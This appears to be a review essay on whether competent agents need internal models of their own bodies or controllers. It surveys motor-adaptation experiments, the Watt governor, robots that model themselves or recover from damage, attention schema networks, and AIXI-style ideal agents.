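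In the experiments, the unconscious part of people's adaptation made their errors larger. The way it developed over time and differed between targets fitted direct changes to the policy rather than planning with a forward model. Hadjiosif and colleagues concede that mirror reversal is an extreme test, and they accept that there is clear evidence that forward models help the brain keep track of the body. But they dispute whether people use these models to plan movements.

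A brain could predict where the cursor should appear, compare the prediction with what it sees, and use the difference to change its policy directly. The forward model would then help detect the error but would not help choose the next command.

Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, looked for such a prediction in 21 volunteers whose hands stayed still as they pushed on a fixed handle to send a cursor towards a target. During training, the cursor always travelled 15 degrees to one side, wherever they pushed. The researchers told them to ignore the cursor and aim at the target, but their pushes drifted the other way, by 40.8 degrees on average. Twelve people who made real reaches with the same false feedback drifted by 11.9 degrees.

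Since the hand never moved, feeling it arrive at the wrong place could not have caused the drift. Szarka and colleagues suggest that the brain predicted a movement from the motor command and compared that prediction with the cursor. Both groups saw the same false feedback, so the difference between them also counts against an explanation based on vision alone. But the pushers could still feel force and touch, and they adapted over three times as much as people who really reached, when the researchers had expected the two groups to adapt about equally.

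On a third account, adaptation corrects a mismatch between where a person feels their hand to be and where they want it to be. The false cursor shifts the felt position, and the person's movements change until the hand feels as if it is in the intended place. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* (2022) set out this account and acknowledged that the evidence for it was correlational. Szarka and colleagues think a prediction based on the motor command could contribute to the felt position, so their results could support a modified version of this account.

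More recent experiments suggest that unconscious adaptation is not one process. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recalibration, which uses prediction errors to keep movements accurate, from implicit aiming, which affects the choice of movement. The researchers showed people the result of each reach 1.5 seconds late, which almost abolishes recalibration, and rotated the feedback so gradually that people could not easily settle on a deliberate strategy. When later asked to reach straight for the target without feedback, people were still off by 10 to 14 degrees.

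The size of this after-effect depended on what people thought had caused their errors. It was 6.4 degrees smaller than in the first experiment when the researchers described the coming rotation in advance, and 9.2 degrees larger when they said only that people's movements tend to drift. Wang and colleagues conclude that people attribute their errors partly to outside interference and partly to their own motor biases, and keep correcting for those biases even when they believe the interference has stopped.

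Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a model of the person's own errors, though the error is a drift in the direction of the hand rather than a fault in how the person makes decisions. If Wang and colleagues are right, studies that treat unconscious adaptation as one process may be measuring a mixture of two, and evidence that one of them changes the policy directly would not settle how the other works. There is still a good case that forward models of the limb help estimate where the limb is, but their role in learning and planning is contested.

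### Control without a copied command

Some theories of movement don't use an efference copy in its usual role. In *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory*, Powers (2010) rearranges von Holst's diagram so that the command goes only to the point where it meets the sensory signal, which in a spinal reflex is a motor neuron. The command then sets a target for the sensory reading, rather than being a copy of anything, and the muscles act until the reading matches the target.

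The physiologist Anatol Feldman developed a similar idea, the equilibrium-point hypothesis, in which the brain sets the muscle lengths at which reflexes begin to act, and the limb moves until its forces balance. A voluntary movement does not trigger the reflex that would resist it, because the brain has shifted the position that the reflex maintains. In active inference, a theory of action related to predictive processing, the brain sends the spinal cord a prediction of what the body should sense. Reflexes then move the limb to make the prediction true, so there is no separate motor command to copy.

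Webb anticipates part of this when she notes that one can describe even a simple feedback loop as containing a predictor, because its goal is also the state it should reach. Copying the goal does not require a forward model. Active inference removes the efference copy but still requires a model of how the body's movements and sensations go together.

None of this accounts for the results from crickets and electric fish. A loop that controls the stretch of a muscle can use one signal as both its command and its target. But a cricket's ears are not sensors in a loop that positions its wings, and its hearing was still inhibited after Poulet and Hedwig cut the nerves to its muscles. So some signal must travel from the system that generates the song to the one that hears it.

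### What the signal carries about the decision

In principle, an efference copy could give the rest of the nervous system a good deal of information about the animal's choices. Webb points out that an animal produces a motor command in several stages and that the copy could branch off at any of them. A copy from an early stage might indicate which target the animal had selected, while one from the last stage might indicate only which muscles were about to contract.

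But an animal, like the robot arm, can predict what a command will do without recording how it chose that command. For example, a sea slug that touches itself while feeding should not withdraw, whatever made it start to feed. Fukutomi and Carlson describe a neuron in the slug's feeding circuit that prevents this by inhibiting the neuron that commands withdrawal. The inhibition requires a signal that the slug is feeding, but not a description of how the slug weighed food against danger. A theory that the brain models its own attention, such as attention schema theory, therefore needs a different kind of evidence.

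Experiments on crickets show the same thing more directly. Crickets rarely sing while researchers are recording from their neurons, so Hedwig started the song by injecting the brain with a drug that activates a neuron that commands singing. The cricket's hearing was still muted in time with the song, even though the experimenter had initiated it.

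## Robots with and without a model of their own bodies

Engineers know what they have built into a machine, whereas biologists have to infer an animal's internal models from its behaviour and neurons. A machine that does its job without a model of its body is therefore a clear counterexample to the claim that competence always requires one. Critics of internal models have proposed several such counterexamples.

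### Machines offered as counterexamples

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small vehicles whose light sensors drive their wheels directly. If each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, more light on the left speeds up the right wheel, and the vehicle turns left towards the light. Randall Beer and his colleagues used simulated evolution to produce neural networks that could do simple tasks, such as catching falling circles while avoiding diamonds, without specifying how the networks should do them. A passive-dynamic walker has no controller. Its legs swing like pendulums as it walks down a gentle slope, but it stops on a level floor.

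Virgo and colleagues place Braitenberg's and Beer's machines between the doorstop and the detective, because these machines respond to their surroundings but also rely on the mechanics of those surroundings and of their own bodies. An observer can still attribute a model to them, but that doesn't show that a competent robot must contain a model it uses.

### The governor on a steam engine

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested that thinking may be less like a computer program than like the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. The governor keeps the engine's speed steady, and van Gelder denied that it contains any representations. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), disagreed. The governor works like this:

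1. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle.
2. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle. When it turns faster, they swing outwards and rise.
3. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so rising arms partly close the valve.
4. Less steam reaches the engine and the flywheel slows down. If it turns too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

At a constant speed, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical. If the spindle turns as fast as the flywheel,

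cos θ = g / (lω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and ω is the speed in radians per second. Arms 30 centimetres long settle at about 34 degrees at 60 revolutions per minute, 53 degrees at 70 and 62 degrees at 80.

Van Gelder gave four reasons for denying that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. First, standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Second, a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make one represent the other. Third, the two don't properly correlate, because the arms lag whenever the speed is changing. Fourth, the arms and the engine continuously affect each other, and he thought this relationship was too subtle for the idea of representation to capture.

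Bechtel replies that an explanation can depend on one thing standing in for another without using the word "representation". The speed of a flywheel can't move a valve directly, so the arms convert it into a form that can. He agrees that something must use a representation, as the valve does here, because correlation alone is not enough. The lag doesn't rule out representation, he argues, because representations can be wrong. He borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's argument that a radiation alarm represents radiation even if it has only ever given false alarms. He also sees no reason why a representation can't help to change the thing it represents.

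Bechtel's replies are convincing, but they show little about models. The governor does differ from Thobani's bicycle spring, because the valve uses the arm angle, while nothing used the spring's length. But the angle only indicates the engine's present speed, with a lag, and nothing in the governor predicts what the engine will do next or represents how strongly it responds to steam. The governor therefore represents the engine's speed but has no body model.

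The governor can't hold the engine at a constant speed when the load changes. Suppose the engine runs at 70 revolutions per minute with the valve half open, and the valve opens by 2 percentage points for each degree the arms drop. If a heavier load requires the valve to be 60% open, the arms must stay 5 degrees lower, so the engine runs at about 66 revolutions per minute for as long as the load stays heavy. Like the proportional rule for the tilting cup, the governor has no integrator to remove the remaining error. Below about 55 revolutions per minute it can't regulate at all, because the arms hang straight down. Somebody also has to adjust the linkage to make the engine run at a different speed, such as 80.

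### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks wanted robots to manage without a central map of their surroundings. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, argued that the architecture of ordinary computers had led AI research in particular directions, and that intelligence in biological systems is completely different. His group's first robot of this kind, Allen, had no central supervisor and no place where sensor readings came together in a map. The website Artificial Human Companions describes a robot of this type with three layers of control:

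1. The lowest layer avoids collisions. If somebody walks up to the robot while it is standing still, it backs away.
2. The next layer makes the robot wander in random directions. If something appears in its path, the lowest layer takes over again.
3. The top layer picks a distant point and heads for it, but the lower layers can still take over when necessary.

If somebody puts a chair in the robot's way, the robot senses it, backs off and sets out again. It has no map showing that part of the floor as clear, so it has nothing to correct. This is the advantage Brooks had in mind when he called the world its own best model.

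The method works as long as the sensors supply what the robot needs to know when it needs it. If the distant point lies behind a U-shaped wall, the robot may drive into the U, back off and drive in again, because it keeps no record of having tried. To return to a charger in another room, it would have to store something about where the charger was. Bechtel mentions a similar argument from the philosophers Clark and Toribio, who think long-range planning about absent things requires richer representations than the governor's.

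The three layers depend on facts about the body, though none of them contains a model of it. For example, the distance at which the robot backs away has to suit its speed and its brakes. The designer can work this out beforehand and store only the distance, as with the gains of the robot arm. If someone then loaded the robot with bricks, it would take longer to stop, and it might hit things because none of the layers would allow for the extra weight.

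Brooks rejected only the representational schemes of traditional AI, which require an objective model of the world in which the system identifies each object and tracks it over time. The historical review *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his complaint that critics often said he rejected every kind of representation.

### A robot that inferred its own shape

A designer can deal with the body in advance only if the body stays the same. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported on a four-legged robot that could work out its own structure and do so again after damage. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how its body tilted. The process went as follows:

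1. The robot made a random movement and recorded the tilt.
2. A program searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way, and kept 15 candidates.
3. It then searched for a new movement on which the candidates' predictions disagreed as much as possible.
4. The robot made that movement, and the program used the result to improve the candidates.
5. After 16 such cycles, the program used the best candidate to design a way of walking, which the robot then carried out.

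When the robot chose movements on which the candidates disagreed, it found the correct arrangement of parts in 13 of 30 attempts. Two versions that used random movements found it 7 and 8 times, with the same number of physical movements and a similar amount of computing. The researchers then used the best model from the attempt whose candidates agreed most closely to design 30 gaits. On the real robot, these gaits produced a clear forward trend that random movements did not, although the distances differed somewhat from the predictions.

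The robot then lost the lower part of one leg. Starting from its best model, it estimated the length of the damaged leg, which was 9.7 centimetres, with an average error of 2.2 centimetres. The versions with random movements had average errors of 4.6 and 5.6 centimetres. With the revised model, the robot produced a new gait that moved it forward.

The robot clearly had a model of its body and used it, since its gait came from the simulated body. But the designers helped it considerably by supplying the physics simulator and restricting the search to flat arrangements of eight limbs. Even with this help, more than half of the original attempts ended with the wrong arrangement. After the damage, the designers fixed the arrangement and let only the sizes of the limbs vary. Bongard and colleagues accepted that robots can recover from damage by physical trial and error without a model, but objected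 that this takes hundreds or thousands of tests, which is usually too slow, costly or risky.

### Self-models learned from video

Later work by Lipson's group replaced the simulated limbs with neural networks that represent the body's shape. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues recorded a robot arm with five depth cameras as it moved at random. They trained a network to calculate how far a given point in space would be from the arm's surface for a given set of joint angles. The trained network was accurate to about 1% of the workspace and took up 1.1 megabytes.

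To touch a ball, a program searches for joint angles at which the calculated distance between the robot's body and the ball's surface is zero. To avoid an obstacle, it applies the same calculation to points on the obstacle and rejects any posture that would cause a collision. The program does all of this before the arm moves, which is the kind of offline use that many researchers want from a model.

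Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, needed only one ordinary camera. They used 10,000 small images of each arm for training and validation and another 2,000 for testing. Their model took up 333 kilobytes. Using the model, an arm traced a spiral in the air and moved around obstacles whose positions the researchers had supplied.

Hu and colleagues then fitted the arm with a bent link. The camera images no longer matched the model's predictions, which revealed the damage, and further training on images of the bent arm made the predictions more accurate again. The researchers measured this recovery by how well the model predicted the arm's appearance, not by how well the arm performed a task.

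*Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022), which applies body models to legged robots, gives reuse as the main reason to build a separate model of the body rather than have the robot learn each task directly. A model of the robot that leaves out its surroundings and its task can be used again for the next task. The advantage over learning without a model is supposed to grow with the complexity of the robot and of the task. On this argument, body models are useful, but a robot with simple, fixed tasks may not need one.

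To learn its own shape from video, a robot also has to know which part of the picture is the robot. Hu and colleagues used colour to separate the arm from the background. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), humanoid robots learned to pick themselves out by comparing the picture with readings from their own joints, and they were right more than 99.5% of the time. The system identified the robot by its current posture rather than by a robot-like shape. A body model trained on the resulting labels was nearly as good as one trained on perfect labels. When the researchers made more of the labels wrong, the model began to include extra parts where a distracting object had been.

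Telling oneself apart from others in a picture is related to recognising signals one has caused. The models in these papers represent only where the robot's body is or would be, not how the robot chooses its movements or what kind of system it is, although some of the papers describe their robots as self-aware.

### Recovery from a stored map of gaits

A damaged robot may not need to identify the damage in order to recover. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) describes an algorithm that keeps the model of the intact robot and learns which gaits designed with that model still work on the damaged one. In most tests, the resulting gaits were several times better than those from Bongard's algorithm, and they were never worse.

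Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, took this further with a six-legged robot. Before the robot went into use, they ran a 40-million-step search on a simulation of its intact body, which took about two weeks on one computer. The search grouped gaits by the share of time each leg spent on the ground and kept the fastest gait in each group. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed.

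If the robot later notices that it has slowed down, it proceeds as follows:

1. It tries the most promising gait on the map and measures its speed.
2. It corrects the prediction for that gait, and for other gaits according to how similar they are to it.
3. It chooses another gait, favouring those with high predicted speeds and those whose predictions are still uncertain.
4. It stops when a gait it has tested reaches at least 90% of the best speed it now predicts for any gait.

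After one test, and ignoring measurement noise, the corrected prediction for a gait is

new prediction = map speed + k × (measured speed − map speed of the tested gait)

where k is the similarity between the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose the map gives 0.30 metres per second for a gait that relies on a broken leg, but the robot manages only 0.05. A similar gait, with k = 0.8 and a map speed of 0.28, drops to 0.08. A very different one, with k = 0.1 and a map speed of 0.22, drops only to about 0.20, so the robot is likely to try it next. One bad test thus rules out a whole family of gaits.

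Cully and colleagues ran 40 trials of the method in each of six conditions and compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. The median speeds, in metres per second, were:

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the method |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg half its length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
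| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically found its new gait in about a minute, after eight tests. A robot arm with eight joints recovered from 14 kinds of damage, usually in less than 30 seconds.

Cully and colleagues correctly stress that the robot does this without diagnosing itself, since no variable in it records a missing leg. But the map is still a kind of body model, because it predicts how fast this particular body will move under different commands, and the robot uses those predictions to decide what to do. Cully and colleagues call the simulator and the correction method "two forms of predictive models". The robot's success also depends heavily on the map. A standard search method they tried without it did not find a working gait.

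The map is a much narrower model than Bongard's simulated robot or Chen's network. Nobody could use it to calculate where the left front foot would land, or whether the robot would fit under a table. A new task that depended on something other than speed, such as carrying a tray level, would need a new map and more simulation. Although the robot doesn't need to identify the damage, an engineer could make a good guess at it from the corrected map. With the middle left leg missing, for example, many of the remaining fast gaits hardly use that leg.

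These results count against the idea that a damaged robot must model its changed body. They don't show that a robot can recover quickly with no body model, because this one began with a good prediction of what its intact body could do. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) argues that many methods that look for a new policy without first modelling the damage implicitly rely on the damaged robot still resembling the simulated one, whereas methods that model the body afresh can handle very large changes.

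### Body models that researchers train in

Many recent robots run on neural networks whose internal variables nobody designed. If such a network contains information about the robot's body, its developers may have explicitly trained it to do so, or the information may have emerged during training because it was useful.

Rapid Motor Adaptation, a 2021 method for four-legged robots, used a walking policy that required information about the robot's own body. During training in simulation, the policy received a compressed summary of facts such as the robot's load, its motor strength and the friction of the ground. A real robot has no direct access to these facts, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate the summary from the robot's recent movements and commands. The summary was not purely a body model, because it also included facts about the ground.

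*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) uses the same two stages for robots whose bodies differ or change. The policy first learns to walk with access to the true joint limits, torque limits and masses. Another network then learns to infer these values from experience, and the policy takes its estimates as input. The researchers made these values a training target, so it is unclear whether the robot would have learned them just by learning to walk.

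Other designers leave the policy unchanged and add a body model alongside it. In *RoboAda* (2026), a network trained on the normal robot calculates, for each movement, which command would have produced it on a normal body. Suppose the policy sends a command of 10 and the arm moves as a normal arm would after a command of 8. If this keeps happening, the body is probably responding at 80% of its normal strength, and the intended movement would require a command of 12.5. To avoid mistaking noise for damage, *RoboAda* compares several hypotheses about the body, including that nothing has changed. A hypothesis gains weight only by predicting movements that were not used to fit it. The system recognises a lasting change within a few batches of actions.

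In *Know Your Body* (2026), a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, controls a robot with the help of a separate body model. The system consults the body model before each action, compares it with the result afterwards and revises it when necessary. It keeps lasting facts separate from temporary ones. If the robot changes its grip on a tool, for example, the system discards its estimate of how the tool sits in the hand but keeps its model of the fingers.

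Designers can also build the robot's body into the structure of its policy. *Body Schema Policy* (2026) arranges a network's internal features along the robot's skeleton, so that the features for each body part use the visual information relevant to that part. On nine whole-body tasks, a humanoid robot succeeded nearly twice as often with this policy as with Diffusion Policy, a widely used method. The policy also matched a general-purpose robot model with 75 times as many parameters. The built-in skeleton is less useful when the robot's low-level controller takes commands that do not correspond to particular body parts.

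A built-in body model greatly reduced the training and computing needed, but the larger network did equally well without one built in. It may have learned something equivalent from its extensive training on robots, but success rates alone can't show whether it did.

### Body models that nobody asked for

In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, using simulations that varied the physical properties of the hand and the cube. The policy, a recurrent network, did not receive these properties as inputs, but researchers could read some physical parameters from its memory. The memory theorem gives reason to expect this wherever different properties called for different movements.

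That means the information can be recovered, but it doesn't show that the policy used it. To test that, researchers would have to change the relevant part of the memory and see whether the hand then moved as if its physical properties had changed. The simulations also varied the cube, so a parameter in the memory might describe the cube rather than the hand.

In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) carried out the most direct recent search for a body model that nobody had designed into the controller. They reasoned that when one robot learns several different tasks in turn, whatever stays the same in its network should be about the robot itself. They used ordinary policies with no self-modelling component and no memory.

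A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, then to turn on the spot, then to hop, and repeated this sequence 50 times. Other robots practised a single behaviour for the same number of training phases. The researchers then gave each trained network the same set of situations and grouped neurons with similar patterns of activity. They called the largest group in each layer the "self" and the rest the "task" neurons, and measured how much each group changed when the robot switched behaviours.

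In the robots that learned several behaviours, the largest group grew to about 80 of the 150 neurons in the first layer. It changed an average of 17 percentage points less than the rest of the network. In robots that only walked, the largest group stayed small and was hardly more stable than the other neurons in the first layer. The researchers found a similar stable group in a six-legged robot and a robot arm.

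They also interfered with the groups while the robot was learning a new behaviour. Freezing the stable group (preventing it from changing) did less harm than freezing an equal number of task neurons, while scrambling the stable group did more harm than scrambling the task neurons. Both differences were small, with medians of 1.6% for freezing and 0.6% for scrambling on the researchers' scale. Their direction held in 93% and 91% of resampled comparisons, respectively.

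This is good evidence that a stable, shared core can develop in a network without anyone designing it. The evidence that the core is a model of the body is much weaker. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues did not try to read the length of a leg or the strength of a motor from the core. The four-legged robot's floor, gravity and sensor format stayed the same across tasks, and training for all three behaviours penalised jerky movement in some way, although they write that the agent is the only thing common to every task. A group of neurons that only turned raw sensor readings into generally useful features could produce the same results.

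The result is harder to interpret because the robot's body stayed the same, and a policy, like a minimal memory, doesn't need to represent a leg length that never changes. A better test would keep the tasks the same and change the body, for example by lengthening one leg. If the stable group models the body, most of the network's changes should then occur in that group, and directly changing the group's activity should make the robot move as if its leg were longer or shorter. As a next step, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues suggest studying robots whose bodies are repaired or extended.

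## Models of the controller itself

A body model predicts what a command will do, but not which command the controller will choose or how often it will choose badly. These choices and mistakes affect how well an agent performs, so it might seem that a competent agent must model them too.

### A learner that allows for its own mistakes

A standard teaching example in reinforcement learning shows how an agent can take account of its own errors without describing them. A learner starts in the bottom left corner of a grid, four squares high and twelve wide, and must reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between these corners are a cliff. The learner loses 1 point for each ordinary step and 100 for stepping onto a cliff square, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 steps, while the safest runs along the top row and takes 17.

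During training, the learner usually takes the action it rates highest, but one time in ten it explores by picking one of the four directions at random. It therefore has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step along the edge, and roughly one crossing in five ends in a fall.

Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in how they rate an action. Both add the immediate reward R to a rating for what comes next:

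Q-learning: R + the highest rating of any action in the next square

Sarsa: R + the rating of the action the learner actually takes in the next square

If the next square is on the edge, ten steps from the goal, Q-learning values it at −10. Sarsa's average includes the 2.5% of cases in which the learner steps off, losing 100 points plus 13 more for the steps of a new attempt. That gives about 0.975 × (−10) + 0.025 × (−113), or −12.6, before counting the risk on later squares. These penalties add up along the edge, so Sarsa rates a path away from the edge higher even though it is four steps longer.

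Sarsa therefore learns a route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning learns the shortest route but keeps falling off it, so it scores worse during training. If the random steps gradually stop, both methods end up on the shortest route.

The error rate can even reverse a preference. *On-Policy Learning* gives the ratings of two actions in the starting state of a different small task:

| Method | Right | Up | Preferred action |
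|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 | Up |
| Sarsa, 10% random actions | 13.04 | 13.95 | Up |
| Sarsa, 20% random actions | 9.27 | 7.90 | Right |

The Sarsa learner has no variable that records how often it errs, and nobody could work this out from the values of the squares alone. A learner that never erred would give the squares the same values if it walked on ice that sent one step in ten in a random direction.

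An explicit record of the error rate would help if the rate suddenly changed. A Sarsa learner told that its random steps were about to stop could not use the news and would have to revise its ratings through experience. A planner that stored a map of the grid and its own error rate could change one number and calculate a new route. Sarsa's success shows that an agent can do without a model of itself while its behavior is steady, but it may adjust faster to changes in its behavior if it has one.

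### Attention schema theory

The best-known argument that brains need a controller model is attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano and colleagues have developed since 2011. They use "attention" to mean the competition among signals for the brain's limited processing capacity. In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) propose that the brain uses a simplified model of this competition, the attention schema, to help control it, much as it uses a model of the body to control the arm. The schema, which they compare to a cartoon sketch, represents attention as something that can take hold of an object and make action possible, but leaves out the neurons that carry it out.

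The theory also tries to explain consciousness. It holds that people who say they are aware of an apple are reporting what the sketch contains. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) treats this as a separate step, because showing that a model of attention would help control attention does not explain why people make claims about awareness.

The regulator theorems bear on the first step, which writers state with different strength. Graziano and Webb say that a model is useful for controlling a complicated system. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, write that "any good controller requires a model of the thing it controls", citing both Conant and Ashby and Francis and Wonham. *Book review*, a post about Graziano's book *Rethinking Consciousness*, calls control without a model "impossible".

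The theorems support only the weaker wording. Conant and Ashby excluded the regulator from the system it regulates, so applying their theorem requires treating attention as a plant with a separate controller. The theorem then implies that a simple, optimal controller responds consistently to the state of attention. Under Francis and Wonham's theorem, the controller needs a copy of the outside disturbances, not of attention.

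Wilterson and Graziano also cite experiments showing that people cannot deliberately sustain attention to something they are unaware of, or suppress that attention if the thing is a distraction. This is evidence that awareness and the control of attention are linked. It supports the existence of a schema only if awareness comes from one, which is the second step of the theory.

*Book review* suggests that a schema could also arise by default, since a brain that builds predictive models of whatever affects its signals would model its own attention whether or not control requires it.

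### Networks with a model of their attention

Wilterson and Graziano tested the claim about control on a simulated agent that had to catch a falling ball with a paddle. The agent saw a grid of 10 by 10 pixels in which random noise turned about half the pixels black. A movable window of 3 by 3 pixels, the "spotlight" of attention, was free of noise. A second grid, the attention schema, showed where the window was. At each of ten time steps, the agent gained half a point if the window contained the ball and lost half a point if it didn't.

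After 150,000 training games, agents with the schema scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking, which means they kept the window on the ball about 85% of the time. When the researchers blanked out the schema during tests, their scores fell sharply. Agents trained without a schema scored only about 0.4, which means they kept the window on the ball about 54% of the time.

The researchers point out that the second group had enough information in principle, because the window was visible as a clear patch in the noise. But the patch can be hard to find. A window containing the ball has one black pixel and eight grey ones, and a typical frame has at least one other block of nine with no more than one black pixel by chance. The agent could remember earlier frames but had no separate record of its own commands. With such a record, it could have added up the window's movements, as the robot arm did for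 its sliding cup.

The schema therefore greatly helped a network of this size, with this much training, but the experiment does not show that the task requires one. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network or longer training might have made up for its absence. It is also debatable whether the schema modelled the agent's decision process. The schema displayed the position of the window, which moved one square at a time on command, much like the paddle or an eye, so in this report's terminology it was close to a body model.

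Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked whether an agent would develop a schema if nobody supplied one. In their version of the game, the second grid contained a square that the agent could move independently of the window. The average scores, with half the pixels noisy, were:

| Condition | Tracking (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
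|---|---|---|
| Agent moves the square as it learned to | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square moves at random during tests | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| No square during tests | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| No square during training or tests | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Square always copies the window | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The agent had learned to use the square to keep track of its attention. A separate network could find the window 60% of the time from the noisy picture alone, and 81% from the picture and the square. The square did not follow the window exactly, but the agent did about as well as one with a perfect copy.

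The square was most useful at intermediate levels of noise. When every pixel outside the window was black, the agent could see the window easily, and moving the square at random did little harm. The agent also had no memory of earlier frames, so it may have used the square partly to store information between frames. Piefke and colleagues suggest that a larger network, or one with a memory, might need a schema less. Their results fit the memory theorem for learning agents. The agent needed to keep information about its attention because its attention varied, mattered to the task and was hard to see.

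Later experiments used transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. Transformers have a built-in attention mechanism that gives some parts of the input more influence than others. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024), a network with a schema learned to predict its own attention while it sorted pictures into two categories. The schema made no significant difference to how well the network sorted them.

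The benefits appeared when networks interacted. One network had to judge whether a record of another's attention was genuine or scrambled. It was right 81% of the time when both networks had schemas and 53% when neither did, hardly better than guessing. Most of the improvement came from the observed network's schema. Accuracy was 71% when only that network had one and 55% when only the judging network did. In a game where two networks coloured a picture together and lost points for overlapping, the average reward was 2.04 when both had schemas, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did.

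Farrell and colleagues conclude that modelling its own attention makes a network easier for others to read. But their schema networks also had a component that switched off parts of their attention, which left a pattern of gaps in the records. The judges may have been recognising that pattern, which a network could produce without predicting itself. Farrell and colleagues adapted their design from *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023), which had also reported better coordination but described the results as preliminary.

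Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, found benefits on ordinary tasks. Their module compresses a transformer's attention into a limited set of patterns and feeds the result back in. Accuracy rose from 79% to 97% on a task that combined two questions about triangles, but only from 83.44% to 83.46% on eye-disease images. Of several language tasks, one improved by nearly 4 percentage points and the rest by less than one. The module reduced accuracy on one dataset under one type of attack with altered images. The comparison networks lacked the module, so extra capacity could explain some of the gains. They also did most of these tasks reasonably well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that controlling attention requires a schema.

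### An ideal agent outside its world

AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, provides a theoretical case against necessity. AIXI chooses each action as follows:

1. It considers every computer program that could be its environment. Such a program takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
2. It discards the programs that do not fit what has happened so far.
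3. It gives each remaining program of length n bits a weight of 2^(−n), so shorter programs count for more.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step.

Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If action A earns 5 points under the first program and none under the second, its expected score is 4 points, so AIXI chooses it over an action that earns 3 points under both.

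According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), no other agent can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. AIXI is not computable in the ordinary sense. A computer could make better and better guesses at its choices, but there might be no way to tell when a guess was final. The environments AIXI considers are all ordinary programs, so none of them contains AIXI. AIXI may model a robot's body, which can be part of the environment, but it does not model the process that chooses its actions.

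This shows that competence, on at least one precise definition, does not logically require a model of the controller. The example has limited force for real machines, because AIXI relies on unlimited computation to calculate in advance what it would do in any future situation. Like Q-learning, it also assumes that its later choices will be the best ones. If a fault made AIXI choose at random one time in ten, it would still plan as if its next choice would be perfect, and it would walk along the edge of the cliff.

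Researchers in embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on, object that AIXI leaves out the fact that every physical agent can be destroyed or altered. Somebody could crush or rewire the computer that makes a robot's decisions, for example. Every environment that AIXI considers accepts actions and returns observations forever, so none of them describes a world in which the agent choosing the actions no longer exists.

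A robot that runs an approximation of AIXI and works beside a hydraulic press could learn that the press crushes cups. It could also consider a program in which its rewards drop to zero permanently once the press closes on its computer. But it has never observed this, and a program in which everything continues as before may fit its history just as well. If its rewards have usually been negative, permanent zeros would even look attractive. The robot would have more difficulty allowing for damage that altered its choices. At best, it could consider a world in which its commands no longer have their usual effects.

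The objection is a good reason not to use AIXI as a blueprint for a robot, but a weaker reason to think that a robot needs a model of its own controller. To stay away from the press, the robot needs to know only that a part in its chest must not be crushed, which is a fact about its body. A designer could also give it a fixed rule to keep its distance. The robot would need to predict its own decisions only if the damage might leave it running but choosing differently.

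### Agents that predict their own choices

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defined Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that does have a model of itself. Like AIXI, it keeps a weighted set of possible environments, but it also keeps a weighted set of policies that it might be following. Each policy gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the agent's actions, as *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains. Self-AIXI rates each available action on the assumption that it will afterwards behave as these policies predict, then takes the action with the highest rating.

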